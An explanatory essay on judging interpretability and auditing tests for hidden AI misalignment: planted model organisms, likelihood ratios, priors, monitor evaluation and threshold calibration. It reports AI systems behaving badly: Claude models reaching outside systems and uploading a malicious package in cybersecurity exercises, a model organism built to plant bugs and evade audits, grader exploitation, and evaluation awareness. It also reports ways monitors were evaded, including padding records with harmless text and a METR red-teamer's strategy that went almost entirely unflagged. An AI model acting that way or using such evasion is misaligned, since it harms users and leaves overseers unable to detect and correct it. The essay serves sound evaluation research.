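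The training methods had no consistent order of difficulty. Integrated DPO usually gave one of the lowest scores with oracles and steering, but the other methods ranked differently depending on the behaviour or technique. The methods ranked similarly on the base models OLMo and Gemma for Italian food, but quite differently for cakes. Replacing the submarine training data with newly generated data generally made the models harder to read, even at the same behavioural strength. Changing only the order of the training data made little difference, but the researchers checked this only for the cake models, where scores were already mostly low.

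The strongest results also depended on having a reference model. When the researchers applied the logit lens to the submarine model's activations alone, without subtracting the reference model's, the score fell from 0.687 to about 0.00001. A developer could compare a new model with an earlier version of it, but the difference would include everything else the model had learned in between. Minder and colleagues made a similar comparison between ten model organisms and base models from before chat training, and their investigator did about as well as before. However, the narrow training in those organisms came last and left a stronger trace than the chat training, an advantage that a behaviour that arose during chat training would not have.

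The study tested only three behaviours, all benign, in very small models. Models of this size are probably incapable of sophisticated deception, and deception in a larger model might leave stronger or weaker traces than a preference for Italian food. Integrated DPO also changes only one stage of training. Szablewski and colleagues expect behaviours from earlier stages to be harder to detect, but they haven't tested this. The study provides stronger evidence that the planting method can change a hit rate severalfold than it does for any particular rate.

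### Whether planted cases set an upper limit

A hit rate on planted cases is a reliable upper limit for real cases only if the real ones are at least as hard to detect on average. Evidence from broad chat training, integrated DPO and distillation suggests that they are, but to rely on the limit we would need some way of knowing which cases are harder.

Mixing unrelated data into the fine-tuning set does not always make planted cases harder to detect. When Minder and colleagues added one unrelated text for every ten fine-tuning texts, the traces became much weaker. With equal amounts of each, no investigator reliably identified even the general subject. Szablewski and colleagues also used equal amounts, but in eight comparisons of oracle accuracy on OLMo models, mixing lowered accuracy substantially in two, raised it substantially in two and left it about the same in four. Among distilled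 models, it lowered accuracy by an average of 17.4 points for students of conversation-trained teachers and raised it by 9.8 points for students of document-trained teachers.

Part of the disagreement may come from differences in the strength of the planted behaviour. Szablewski and colleagues kept that strength constant, but in one of the three models that Minder and colleagues used for this experiment, mixing in other data weakened the false beliefs along with the traces. This can't be the whole explanation, because the beliefs weakened much less in the other two models. The two teams also used different tools, and one of the datasets that Szablewski and colleagues mixed in contained about 36 percent duplicates, so it was less varied than they intended.

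Real cases can also be easier to detect than planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues trained AuditBench's models not to confess, but a model that acquired a bias by accident might admit to it when asked. The planted preference for Italian food appears in about one in eight replies to relevant prompts, while a real tendency to flatter users might appear in half of all conversations. A test with a hit rate of 20 percent on weak or well-concealed planted behaviours could find much more than 20 percent of real behaviours that are stronger or less concealed.

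We can reasonably expect a test that compares a model with its predecessor to be less sensitive to behaviours from broad training than to those of narrowly trained model organisms. But this prediction covers only one kind of test and one kind of case. A company that treated 41 percent as a guaranteed maximum would be assuming that real cases are always harder to detect than planted ones, which nobody has established.

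### Weighting the hit rates by type of case

If researchers know a test's sensitivity for each type of case, they can calculate it for any mixture of those types:

Se(target) = w₁Se₁ + w₂Se₂ + … + w_K Se_K

Here Se₁ is the sensitivity for the first type, w₁ is that type's share of the cases in the target population, and the shares add up to 1. The shares cover only models that have the behaviour, so they are separate from the base rate, which affects predictive values and any probabilities the test outputs.

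In the invented study, sensitivity was 1.0 for the ten models that often showed the behaviour and 0.60 for the ten that rarely did, so the team's 0.80 is the weighted sum with equal shares. If 90 percent of real cases were of the rare kind, the sensitivity would be

0.1 × 1.0 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.64

The formula is easy to apply, but nobody knows the shares for real models. Suppose every real case resembled either the average trained model or the average distilled model in the study by Szablewski and colleagues, and we treat oracle accuracy as a sensitivity. If w is the share that resembles trained models, then

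Se(target) = 41.1w + 16.3(1 − w)

in percent. With w unknown, the answer could be anywhere from 16 to 41 percent. It would be 29 percent if the two types were equally common, but there is no particular reason to think they are.

Even this range depends on real cases resembling one of the two types. If a fifth of them resemble neither, and the test could find anywhere from none to all of that fifth, the range widens to between 13 and 53 percent. If none of them resemble either type, the formula gives no information.

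The two averages also hide differences within each type. The 41.1 percent depends on how many models the researchers made by each method. If real cases were most like the integrated models, the relevant figure would be 10.8 percent, which is outside the range of 16 to 41 even though the average for trained models includes the integrated ones. Bounds that hold for any mixture of the types studied must use the lowest and highest rates among the separate groups (the strata), not the averages of larger categories.

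Specificity works the same way, with shares of the different types of clean model.

### What would support a claim about real models

The unknown share of each type matters less if the test does about equally well on all of them. If its sensitivity were between 0.75 and 0.85 for every type, it would also be in that range for any mixture of types. Szablewski and colleagues recommend that benchmarks include several training methods, data sources and base models, as well as students of DPO-trained teachers, with the strength of the behaviour matched within each comparison. A stricter check would be to develop the test on some construction methods and then apply it, unchanged, to models made by a method its developers had never used. Success there would suggest that the test doesn't depend on traces left by one method, which would make success on real cases more likely, though not certain.

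Showing a sensitivity of at least 0.90 separately for each of five construction methods would take 145 planted models by NASA's standard of 29 hits out of 29, and the test would have to find all of them.

Better evidence would come from behaviours that arose naturally and were discovered after the test. Medical researchers already collect this kind of evidence. *Performance and safety of a multi-cancer early detection test* describes PATHFINDER 2, a study of a blood test for many kinds of cancer in people not suspected of having cancer. The researchers followed all participants for 12 months and counted the cancers that doctors diagnosed in that time, including those the blood test had missed. Participants with a negative result had no further examinations to confirm that they were healthy.

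A developer could do something similar by running a fixed test on every model before release, saving the results, and comparing them with problems that users or auditors discover later. Unlike doctors, developers can also store a model's weights and try a new test on the old model years later. The people running the new test would have to be unaware of the problems found since release, and the rule for what counts as a hit would have to be set in advance.

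This estimate would still be imperfect. It would leave out any behaviour that neither the test nor anyone else discovers, so the measured sensitivity would apply only to behaviours that eventually come to light. Verification bias would probably affect it too, since developers would investigate flagged models more thoroughly. Even so, a few dozen such cases would be better evidence about real models than hundreds of additional model organisms made by one familiar method.

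Usher-Smith and colleagues advise researchers to report enough detail for readers to judge how performance varies between subgroups. In the cancer study, for example, the blood test had a sensitivity of 47.5 percent when the researchers left out prostate cancer, and 54.9 percent when they also left out breast cancer. For an interpretability test, useful ways to group cases include how the behaviour got into the model, how often it appears, how narrow its trigger is, and whether the tester had a reference model.

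A report should give the number of cases and hits in each stratum, so that readers who expect a different mix can recalculate the overall hit rate and see how many cases it depends on. In the invented study, a reader who thinks most real cases are the rare kind is relying almost entirely on 6 hits out of 10, which has a Wilson interval of 31 to 83 percent.

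## What a positive or negative result says about a model of unknown status

Suppose the invented team runs its test on a model that a company is about to release. Nobody planted anything in this model, and nobody knows whether it has the behaviour. The company wants to know how likely the model is to have the behaviour if the test flags it, and how likely if the test doesn't.

The team's PPV of 0.889 doesn't answer this, because it assumes a base rate of 40 percent. Likelihood ratios avoid the problem. They compare how often a result occurs among models that have the behaviour with how often it occurs among models that don't:

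LR+ (for a flag) = sensitivity / (1 − specificity) = 0.80 / 0.067 = 12

LR− (for no flag) = (1 − sensitivity) / specificity = 0.20 / 0.933 = 0.21

To update on a result, multiply the odds by its likelihood ratio:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

If the company started with a 5 percent probability that the model has the behaviour (its prior), the odds were 1 to 19. A flag raises the odds to 12 to 19, or 39 percent. No flag lowers them to 0.21 to 19, or 1.1 percent. A flagged model therefore probably doesn't have the behaviour, but 39 percent is more than enough to justify a closer look.

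### What each result depends on

The probability that a flagged model has the property being tested for depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. The team's 30 controls are compatible with rates from 2 to 21 percent, and that probability would be 68 percent at the lowest rate and 17 percent at the highest. The same uncertainty hardly affects a negative result, which would leave a probability of 1.1 percent at the lowest rate and 1.3 percent at the highest.

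How much a negative result lowers the probability depends mainly on sensitivity. At the lower end of the team's interval, 0.58, LR− is 0.45 and a negative result lowers the probability from 5 percent to 2.3 percent. If sensitivity were 2.5 times lower on real cases than on planted ones, about the drop that Szablewski and colleagues found between trained and distilled models, sensitivity on real cases would be 0.32. LR− would be 0.73, and a negative result would lower the probability only to 3.7 percent.

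How informative a negative result is depends on the test's sensitivity on real cases, which is the number the team knows least about. If the test flagged real cases at the same rate as clean models, both likelihood ratios would be 1, and neither a positive nor a negative result would provide any information.

The team can give an interval for the likelihood ratio itself. The usual method works on the logarithm, and for a negative result it gives

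ln(LR−) ± 1.96 × √[1/FN − 1/(TP + FN) + 1/TN − 1/(TN + FP)]

With 4 missed models and 28 unflagged controls, the negative likelihood ratio (LR−) is between 0.09 and 0.52. This range accounts only for sampling error, and it does not include the ratio of 0.73 that results from the weaker transfer to real cases.

### Disagreement about the prior

Doctors can often estimate the prior probability of a disease from how many similar patients had it. Nobody has such a count for hidden misalignment, where a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend and conceals them. In a pilot report on the risk that its models would sabotage its work, Anthropic (2025) wrote that it didn't understand the possible routes to harm well enough to agree on a precise probability.

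Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, which covers Claude Opus 4.6, argues for a low prior on misalignment without giving a number. People had used earlier models widely without seeing signs of coherent misaligned goals, and Anthropic had trained Opus 4.6 in a similar way. When its researchers deliberately tried to produce misaligned models, small changes to ordinary training didn't readily make the models coherently or subtly misaligned. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on the more capable Claude Mythos Preview, gives less weight to the comparison with earlier models because the jump in capability was larger.

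The clean record of earlier models is also a negative result. Either there was nothing to detect or the monitoring missed it, and a similar test might miss the same thing again. Anthropic accepts that a misaligned model could in principle do nothing noticeable for months after release, but considers this very unlikely for models up to the level of Opus 4.6. If a low prior is based on earlier models passing similar tests, another pass is not entirely new evidence.

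Anthropic's next report, in August 2026, raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator thezvi agrees with Anthropic that severe misalignment across a broad range of situations is very unlikely, but disputes some of the reasons. For example, thezvi argues that evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, could undermine audits considerably, and more so if the model is dangerously misaligned. If that is right, audits have the lowest sensitivity for dangerously misaligned models, which are the most important to detect.

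An evaluator can't settle these arguments, but can report the likelihood ratios and let readers supply their own priors.

| Probability before the test | After a flag | After no flag, sensitivity 0.80 | After no flag, sensitivity 0.32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| 5% | 39% | 1.1% | 3.7% |
| 20% | 75% | 5.1% | 15% |
| 50% | 92% | 18% | 42% |

The column for a flag assumes a sensitivity of 0.80. Readers who start with prior probabilities of 1 percent and 20 percent will still disagree after the test, but if they accept the same sensitivity, they can agree on how much the result should change their odds.

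### When two negative results count as two

A company will usually run more than one test. If two tests have sensitivities Se₁ and Se₂, the probability that both miss a model with the behaviour is

P(both miss) = (1 − Se₁)(1 − Se₂) + c

where c is the covariance between their misses. It is zero if the tests err independently. If every model that the better test misses also escapes the other, P(both miss) equals the better test's own miss rate. The likelihood ratio for two negative results is P(both miss) divided by the probability that neither test flags a clean model.

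Suppose the team has two tests, each with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.933. If their errors are independent, together they miss 4 percent of models with the behaviour, and two negative results lower a 5 percent prior to 0.2 percent. If the tests always agree, together they miss 20 percent, and the probability after two negative results is 1.1 percent, the same as after one.

Tests that work in different ways can still miss the same cases. In the invented study, sensitivity was 1.0 for behaviours that appeared often and 0.60 for those that appeared rarely. If the second test has the same pattern, and the two err independently within each group, both will miss 16 percent of the rare cases, or 8 percent of the total. That is twice the 4 percent expected if their errors were fully independent, because the rare cases are harder for both tests.

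The team should report how many planted models both tests missed, but 20 models are too few to show whether the tests miss independently. If they do, the expected number of joint misses is 0.8. If the team observes one, the Wilson interval for the joint miss rate is 1 to 24 percent, which includes 20 percent, the rate at which the second test would catch nothing the first had missed.

The choice of a second test can matter a great deal, as some incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 show. Claude models gained access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. Anthropic later ran one of its monitors, a prompted Claude model, on the records of these incidents. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository while repeatedly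 writing that it was in a simulation. The monitor flagged about 1 percent of the model's actions when the records included its written reasoning, and about 50 percent after the researchers removed that reasoning.

In another incident, however, removing the reasoning would have caused the monitor to miss the harm. It flagged an internal research model because the model's reasoning described the harm, while the actions alone raised no flags. A monitor that reads the reasoning and one that reads only the actions would therefore have missed different incidents, whereas two monitors that both treated the written reasoning as true would probably have missed the same one.

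Anthropic's tests of another model, Claude Opus 4.8, raise a similar concern. Its predecessor, Opus 4.7, summarised Opus 4.8's training transcripts and scored how well it followed Anthropic's written principles. A variant of Opus 4.7 was also one of the two investigators in the automated audit. Agreement between these tests may show only that models from one family judge alike. In the system card (the document that describes a model's tests at release), Anthropic acknowledges that the scores may carry over Opus 4.7's biases. It also checked whether the judge favoured work labelled as Claude's, but that check can't reveal mistakes that both models make. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute and another outside group help, although they covered fewer scenarios.

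A tool that reads activations might miss different cases from a tool that reads text. In about 0.1 percent of Opus 4.8's training episodes, the model wrote about satisfying a grader in ways that departed from the task. A tool that puts activations into words found signs of exploiting the grader in about 0.5 percent of the episodes sampled. The extra detections may be cases that were invisible in the text, or they may be false alarms. Anthropic considers some of the cases benign. Finding out how many of the extra detections were correct would require cases whose status is known.

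### How a developer argues from finding nothing

In its reports on Claude Opus 4, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, Anthropic uses model organisms to argue that its audits would probably have found serious misalignment. The audits are mostly behavioural and rely less on interpretability.

| Model | What Anthropic says about detection | Part played by interpretability | A limit Anthropic admits |
|---|---|---|---|
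| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | The audit has a "reasonable ability" to detect misaligned behaviour | No significant use | The audit has probably missed some rare behaviours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | The methods catch "at least the large majority" of the behaviours studied | Several person-weeks of open-ended investigation | The model organisms were weaker models |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Audits succeeded in all earlier exercises but missed the newest model organism | Suppressing the model's internal signs of recognising a test | Audits provide less evidence about misalignment confined to narrow contexts |

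None of these statements is an overall detection rate. The evidence behind "the large majority" consists of one model that researchers had made hard to catch, 7 of 10 behaviours that they had induced with instructions, four models from realistic variants of ordinary training, and the three overt saboteurs. The total is 15 hits out of 18, but 0.83 is not a valid sensitivity because the exercises differed in their methods, hit rules and target models. A brief manual review also found concerning behaviour, to a lesser degree, in all four baseline models that were compared with the models from realistic training. A rule that counted any concerning behaviour as a hit would have flagged those baselines too.

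Anthropic designed the newest model organism to evade auditing, and the audit missed it. The model added bugs to code only after it had worked through several separate contexts with the same external memory file. Anthropic points out that its current internal use doesn't trigger this behaviour, and that other monitoring detected both the behaviour and the data used to train it. Still, Anthropic's auditors caught only one of the two organisms it had deliberately made hard to find. That result is more relevant to well-hidden misalignment than the 15 out of 18.

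The clearest statement about interpretability concerns Opus 4.6. Anthropic considers it "likely, though not certain" that the investigation would have caught coherent misaligned goals active in a broad variety of contexts, but doesn't think it would be likely to catch misalignment that was inactive in the contexts its researchers studied. This usefully specifies the kind of misalignment, but readers have to guess the strength of the evidence. If false alarms are negligible, LR− is 0.30 if "likely" means 70 percent and 0.10 if it means 90 percent.

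Researchers suppressed Mythos Preview's internal representations associated with recognising a test and looked for worse behaviour. They found modest increases in some kinds of misbehaviour and limited effects on others, such as deception and power-seeking. Anthropic says it has no direct evidence that this method would reliably reveal a model that misbehaves only when it thinks a situation is real. Because the method's sensitivity is unknown, the likelihood ratio for the limited effect on deception is also unknown.

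The same report has much better figures for the automated monitors that read records of the model's work. A staff member at METR, an independent evaluator, spent three weeks trying to get past them. The current version of one monitor flags about 1 percent of ordinary internal traffic. Treating all those flags as false alarms gives a likelihood ratio for each kind of attack.

| Attack | Share flagged | LR− |
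|---|---|---|
| Hard cases from a monitoring benchmark | 87% | 0.13 |
| The same cases with 200,000 tokens of harmless text before and after | 32% | 0.69 |
| The best strategy a person devised in METR's exercise | about 0% | about 1 |

These ratios apply to a single record, not to a whole model. Anthropic also considers the second test less realistic, because the monitor normally runs many times during a long record. But the ratios show that one overall detection rate would mislead, because an unflagged record is good evidence against an ordinary attack but no evidence against the best one.

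Outside reviewers have accepted Anthropic's conclusions more readily than its arguments. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) released *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* with an internal review and one by METR. Both reviews endorsed the risk level but doubted some of the argument and evidence. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence on Opus 4.6 generally clear, with some places where more analysis would help.

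The cybersecurity incidents later revealed a real miss. Anthropic wrote that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It had seen milder forms of the same behaviour, but had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real. It expects that its testing still has other gaps.

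Anthropic found no sign in these incidents that the models had goals beyond the exercise or tried to evade oversight, so its earlier, narrower claim about coherent hidden goals may still be right. But the incidents show that a reader would have been wrong to take that claim as a general assurance about harmful behaviour. They also can't be used to calculate a detection rate, because nobody knows how many other problems the audits caught or missed.

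### Wording a negative finding

"The test found no evidence of a hidden loyalty" would be true of an excellent test and of a useless one. A better sentence names the kind and strength of loyalty that the test could have found. If the invented team's planted behaviour were a loyalty to one country, it could write:

> The test did not flag this model. In validation, it flagged 10 of 10 models fine-tuned to have a loyalty that showed in most replies, and 6 of 10 fine-tuned to have one that showed in about one reply in fifty. It also flagged 2 of 30 models with no planted loyalty. The negative result is therefore evidence against a loyalty of this kind that shows often, and weaker evidence against one that shows rarely. Nobody has measured the test's sensitivity to loyalties that arise in ordinary training or appear only after a trigger.

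Readers can use the counts to calculate a likelihood ratio for a negative result (LR−) at each strength. For the rare loyalty, LR− is 0.4/0.933, or 0.43, so a negative result lowers a 5 percent prior to 2.2 percent. Since 6 hits out of 10 are compatible with a sensitivity as low as 31 percent, the ratio could be as weak as 0.74. For the frequent loyalty, the test missed none, so the ratio calculated from the counts is zero. The team still shouldn't report that it has ruled the loyalty out, because 10 hits out of 10 are compatible with a sensitivity as low as 72 percent, which gives a ratio of 0.30.

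Some researchers already state such limits plainly when they publish findings. In one set of audits, Anthropic chose its main case studies from transcripts in which the model didn't write that it was in an evaluation, but said this was "far from enough to confidently rule out" subtler forms of evaluation awareness. An evaluator with no known cases of a kind of behaviour can likewise say that the likelihood ratio for it is unknown. A cautious reader would then leave their prior for that kind of behaviour unchanged.

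## What "calibrated" can mean

The invented team could call its test "calibrated" and mean any of four things. It might have compared the test's scores with the known strengths of the behaviour in a set of models. It might have set the threshold to give a chosen false-alarm rate on its clean controls, or checked that a score of 0.9 is right nine times in ten. Or it might only mean that its report claims no more than the evidence supports. Checking these claims requires different known cases, and a test can meet one of them while failing the others.

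### Comparison with known standards

In metrology, the science of measurement, calibration applies to instruments. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, JCGM (2012), defines it as an operation in two steps. A laboratory first records what the instrument shows for standards of known value, with the uncertainty of both. It then uses these records to work out how to convert later readings into measurements. If a scale shows 10.2 for a 10-kilogram weight and 20.4 for a 20-kilogram weight, later readings should be divided by 1.02. Calibration leaves the scale itself reading 2 percent too high. Changing the scale so that it shows 10.0 would be adjustment, which JCGM treats as a separate operation.

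This definition covers quantities, so it suits a score better than a yes-or-no verdict. The next edition of the vocabulary has more on classifications, but it was still a committee draft in January 2026, according to JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026).

For an interpretability test, the standards would be cases where the structure's strength is known, such as synthetic activations, the graded steering vectors that Luo and colleagues built, or model organisms whose behaviour researchers have measured.

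Partial ground truth supports a calibration over the range of the standards, for cases that affect the test in the same way as the standards do. Clinical chemists call this second condition commutability. A reference solution can't calibrate a blood test that reacts differently to the solution and to patients' blood. Model organisms can fail in the same way. In the study by Szablewski and colleagues, the logit lens gave very different readings for two submarine models of similar behavioural strength, so no single curve could convert its readings into strength. An author should therefore say how the standards were made:

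> The table gives the test's average score, with its standard error, for models we fine-tuned on example conversations until they showed the behaviour in 2, 10, 30 or 80 percent of replies.

### A threshold set on a control set

Researchers also call a threshold calibrated when they have chosen it to give a particular false-alarm rate. They run the test on cases without the structure and set the threshold at, say, the 95th percentile of the scores, so that the test flags 5 percent of those cases. This procedure requires no examples of the structure, so it does not measure sensitivity.

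Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (*Beyond AUROC*, 2026) tested detectors that use a language model's internals to recognise jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around the model's safety training. They set the threshold of one detector, a linear probe, to flag 5 percent of ordinary prompts, using 200 from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then ran it on harmless prompts from real users in the ToxicChat and WildChat collections.

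| Model | ToxicChat prompts flagged | WildChat prompts flagged | Jailbreaks caught | Jailbreaks caught after re-setting the threshold on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 19.8% | 23.2% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3 | 12.4% | 17.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 25.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | 15.2% | 76.5% | 40.3% |

With 200 calibration prompts, chance could explain a rate of up to about 9 percent, but these rates were higher. The probe's training data included other Dolly prompts as examples of harmless text, and Dolly prompts tended to score lower than real users' prompts. A much larger share of the real prompts therefore reached the threshold that 5 percent of Dolly prompts reached.

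Recalibrating the threshold on ToxicChat lowered the false-alarm rate on other ToxicChat prompts to roughly 3 to 5 percent, but the probe then caught fewer jailbreaks. On three of the four models, it caught almost none of the attacks in one family, which add a specially constructed string to the prompt. Both thresholds were "calibrated to 5 percent", so readers can tell which one was used only if the report names the control set.

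A change of text can also lower the rate. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) set a probe's threshold to flag 10 percent of positions in the Pile, a large collection of text. The paper reports that the probe flagged 10.1 percent of positions in other Pile text, 12.7 percent in a set of chat instructions and 3.8 percent in answers with many numbers. It does not call these false-positive rates, because nobody had established which positions involved memorised text. The same caution applies to any control set whose members nobody has checked.

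A threshold can also stop giving its intended false-alarm rate when the text stays the same but the model changes. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, kept a probe and its threshold, set for a 1 percent false-alarm rate, fixed while updating the language model. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons, and in the worst case it rose from 1.01 to 15.12 percent. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, because it depends only on how the scores rank the cases. If an update adds the same amount to every score, the ranking stays the same but more harmless prompts cross the threshold. Resetting the threshold with stored harmless prompts restored the target rate in all nine comparisons from the first phase of the study.

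*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) uses the calculation behind NASA's 29 cracks to find how many negative cases a control set needs to support a threshold. If the threshold is set at the highest score among the negative cases, limiting false alarms to 5 percent with 95 percent confidence takes 59 independent cases, and a 10 percent limit takes 29. The invented team's 30 controls could therefore support a limit of 10 percent but not 5. In one experiment Gao had only 23 negative cases, so he set no threshold and did not count the resulting absence of false alarms as a success.

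Having enough negative cases doesn't help if they differ in kind from the cases the test is later used on. In another experiment, 100 negative cases gave a threshold with an upper limit of 8.9 percent on the false positive rate, but it flagged 14 of 75 new negative cases, or 18.7 percent. If both groups had come from the same population, the probability of 14 or more flags would have been about 0.002.

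One partial remedy is to use several kinds of control. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), which describes a detector for watermarks in text, set the threshold for a 1 percent false-positive rate on one model's unmarked output and found that the detector flagged up to 4.7 percent of human writing. Setting the threshold with four sources of unmarked text kept the rate near 1 percent on all four but modestly reduced detection. The rate on a fifth source could still be higher.

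For the probe on Llama-2, a truthful sentence would be:

> We set the threshold so that the test flagged 5 percent of 200 harmless prompts from Dolly. At that threshold, it flagged 20 percent of 500 harmless prompts from ToxicChat.

### Scores that match observed frequencies

A score is calibrated as a probability if, among all the cases that receive a score of s, a share s has the structure:

P(structure present | score = s) = s

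A reliability diagram shows how well calibrated a test is. The researcher sorts the cases into bins by score and plots one point for each bin, with the average score on the horizontal axis and the share of positive cases on the vertical axis. If the test is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean the scores are too high, and points above it mean they are too low. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), most of the curves lie above the diagonal, so the probes underestimated how often a conversation was high-stakes. However, a language model assigned the labels, so the diagrams compare the probes' scores with that model's judgments.

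Two common measures reduce the comparison to a number. For n cases with scores pᵢ and true answers yᵢ (1 if the structure is present and 0 if not), the Brier score is

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the points and the diagonal, weighted by the number of cases n_b in each bin b:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |average score in b − share of positives in b|

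Lower is better for both ECE and the Brier score. Suppose a probe scores 50 models at 0.8 and another 50 at 0.2, and 30 of the first group and 10 of the second have the behaviour. The ECE is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10, and the Brier score is 0.22. A useless probe that scored all 100 models at 0.4 would have a perfect ECE of 0, because 40 of the 100 have the behaviour, but its Brier score would be worse, at 0.24. For this reason, *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) uses the Brier score as a main outcome and ECE only as a secondary check.

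ECE also depends on the choice of bins, and small samples bias it. If the invented team spread its 50 models evenly over ten bins, each bin would have five. A bin with 4 positives out of 5 has a Wilson interval of 38 to 96 percent, which is compatible with a wide range of scores. If all five models in a bin had a perfectly calibrated score of 0.5, the gap between the score and the observed share of positives would still average 0.19.

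Good ranking doesn't guarantee calibrated scores. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) describes probes that ranked correct medical statements above incorrect ones but had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.341. Platt scaling, which uses labelled cases to fit a curve that converts scores into probabilities, reduced this to 0.135. Recalibrating this way requires one set of known cases to fit the curve and another to check it.

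### What happens when the base rate changes

A reliability diagram describes scores at one base rate. Suppose half the models in a validation set have the behaviour, and 90 percent of the models that score 0.9 have it. A score of 0.9 is then nine times as common among models with the behaviour as among models without it (a likelihood ratio of 9). For example, 9 percent of models with the behaviour and 1 percent of models without it might receive that score.

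Now take 10,000 models of which 1 percent, or 100, have the behaviour. If the distribution of scores within each group stays the same, 9 of the 100 will score 0.9, and so will 99 of the other 9,900. Only 9 of these 108 models, or 8 percent, have the behaviour. *Shift Happens* (2021) gives the general formula, which for a yes-or-no question is

p_new = p × (π_new/π_old) / [p × (π_new/π_old) + (1 − p) × (1 − π_new)/(1 − π_old)]

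Here p is the original score, and π_old and π_new are the two base rates. With p = 0.9, π_old = 0.5 and π_new = 0.01, the result is 0.083. A model in the new population would need an original score of 0.999 to have a 90 percent chance of having the behaviour.

*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) reports how large the error can be in practice. A detector's PPV averaged 0.955 on two datasets in which at least 82 percent of cases were positive, but it was 0.183 on a third in which 10.5 percent were positive. Bayes' rule gave a predicted PPV of 0.177 for the third dataset, using that dataset's own base rate and hit rate. Someone applying the rule to unreleased language models would have to assume both rates.

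The adjustment fails if the scores within either group change. If real cases are weaker than planted ones, a score of 0.9 may no longer be nine times as common among models with the behaviour. Partial ground truth therefore supports a statement about the validation set and a conditional one about other base rates. With enough known cases, an author could write:

In a validation set where half the models had the planted behaviour, 90 percent of the models scoring about 0.9 had it. If only 1 percent of models had the behaviour, and the score distributions for models with and without it did not change, that share would fall to 8 percent.

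### Why the known cases can't settle the rest

Suppose an evaluator knows the status of 50 models and wants to know whether a test's scores are calibrated on 1,000 others. Two possible populations contain the same 50 known models, and each model gets the same score in both. Of the unknown models that score 0.9, 90 percent have the behaviour in the first population and none do in the second. The evaluator has the same data in either case, so any analysis of those data gives the same answer for both populations, and an answer of "calibrated" is wrong for the second.

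A better statistical method can't get around this, because the populations differ only in cases that nobody has checked. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this for classifiers. A researcher who knows everything about the old population, but only the inputs of the new one, still can't determine a classifier's accuracy on the new one. The researcher also needs assumptions about how the populations differ that leave only one possible relation between inputs and labels in the new population.

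They show that two standard assumptions can give different answers from the same data. Suppose the invented test flags 10 percent of a company's models. If a flag means the same as it did in the validation study, a flagged model has an 89 percent chance of having the behaviour. If instead sensitivity and specificity are the same as in the study, the base rate must be about 4.5 percent, and a flagged model has only a 36 percent chance. Both assumptions fit the known cases and the 10 percent flag rate.

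### What an assumption can guarantee

If the evaluator had chosen the 50 known models at random from all 1,050, and several of them had both scored 0.9 and had the behaviour, the second imaginary population would be very unlikely. Random selection justifies assuming exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the known and new cases is equally likely. Conformal prediction uses this assumption to give error guarantees for any predictor, however inaccurate.

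Suppose the team's 30 controls and a new clean model are exchangeable. The new model's score is then equally likely to have any rank among the 31. If the team flags only models that score above every control, the false-alarm probability is therefore at most 1 in 31, or about 3.2 percent.

That figure is an average over all the sets of 30 controls the team might have drawn. The set it did draw may give a threshold that is too low. If the controls are independent, the upper limit on the false positive rate at that threshold, with 95 percent confidence, is 9.5 percent. This is why a 5 percent conformal guarantee needs only 19 controls, while Gao's rule requires 59.

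For a yes-or-no question, conformal prediction can also return a set of answers, usually "yes", "no" or both, and guarantee that the set contains the truth at least 90 percent of the time. This guarantee is also an average over all models. If 1 percent of models have the behaviour, a predictor that always answers "no" is right 99 percent of the time, so it meets the guarantee while missing every model with the behaviour. A separate guarantee for models with the behaviour would need known positives that are exchangeable with the real ones, and planted models probably aren't.

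Without labels from the new population or an assumption linking it to the old one, keeping the guarantee makes the method almost useless. A result proved in *Conformal Calibration Transfer* (Doula, 2026) implies that, in the worst case, a method with a 90 percent guarantee on yes-or-no questions must return both answers at least 80 percent of the time.

A weaker guarantee is possible when the population changes after calibration. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) shows that the false-alarm rate can rise by at most the total variation distance between the old and new populations. This distance is the largest difference between their probabilities for any one event. With a nominal rate of 5 percent and a distance of 0.10, the false-alarm rate is at most 15 percent. The paper adds that a small sample from the new population can't by itself establish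 the distance.

Researchers can test such an assumption if they can label a random sample of the new population and compare the results directly, as Gao did with the 75 new negative cases. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024) suggests labelling a second sample from one target population to find out which properties stayed stable, then assuming that those properties are also stable in similarly constructed populations.

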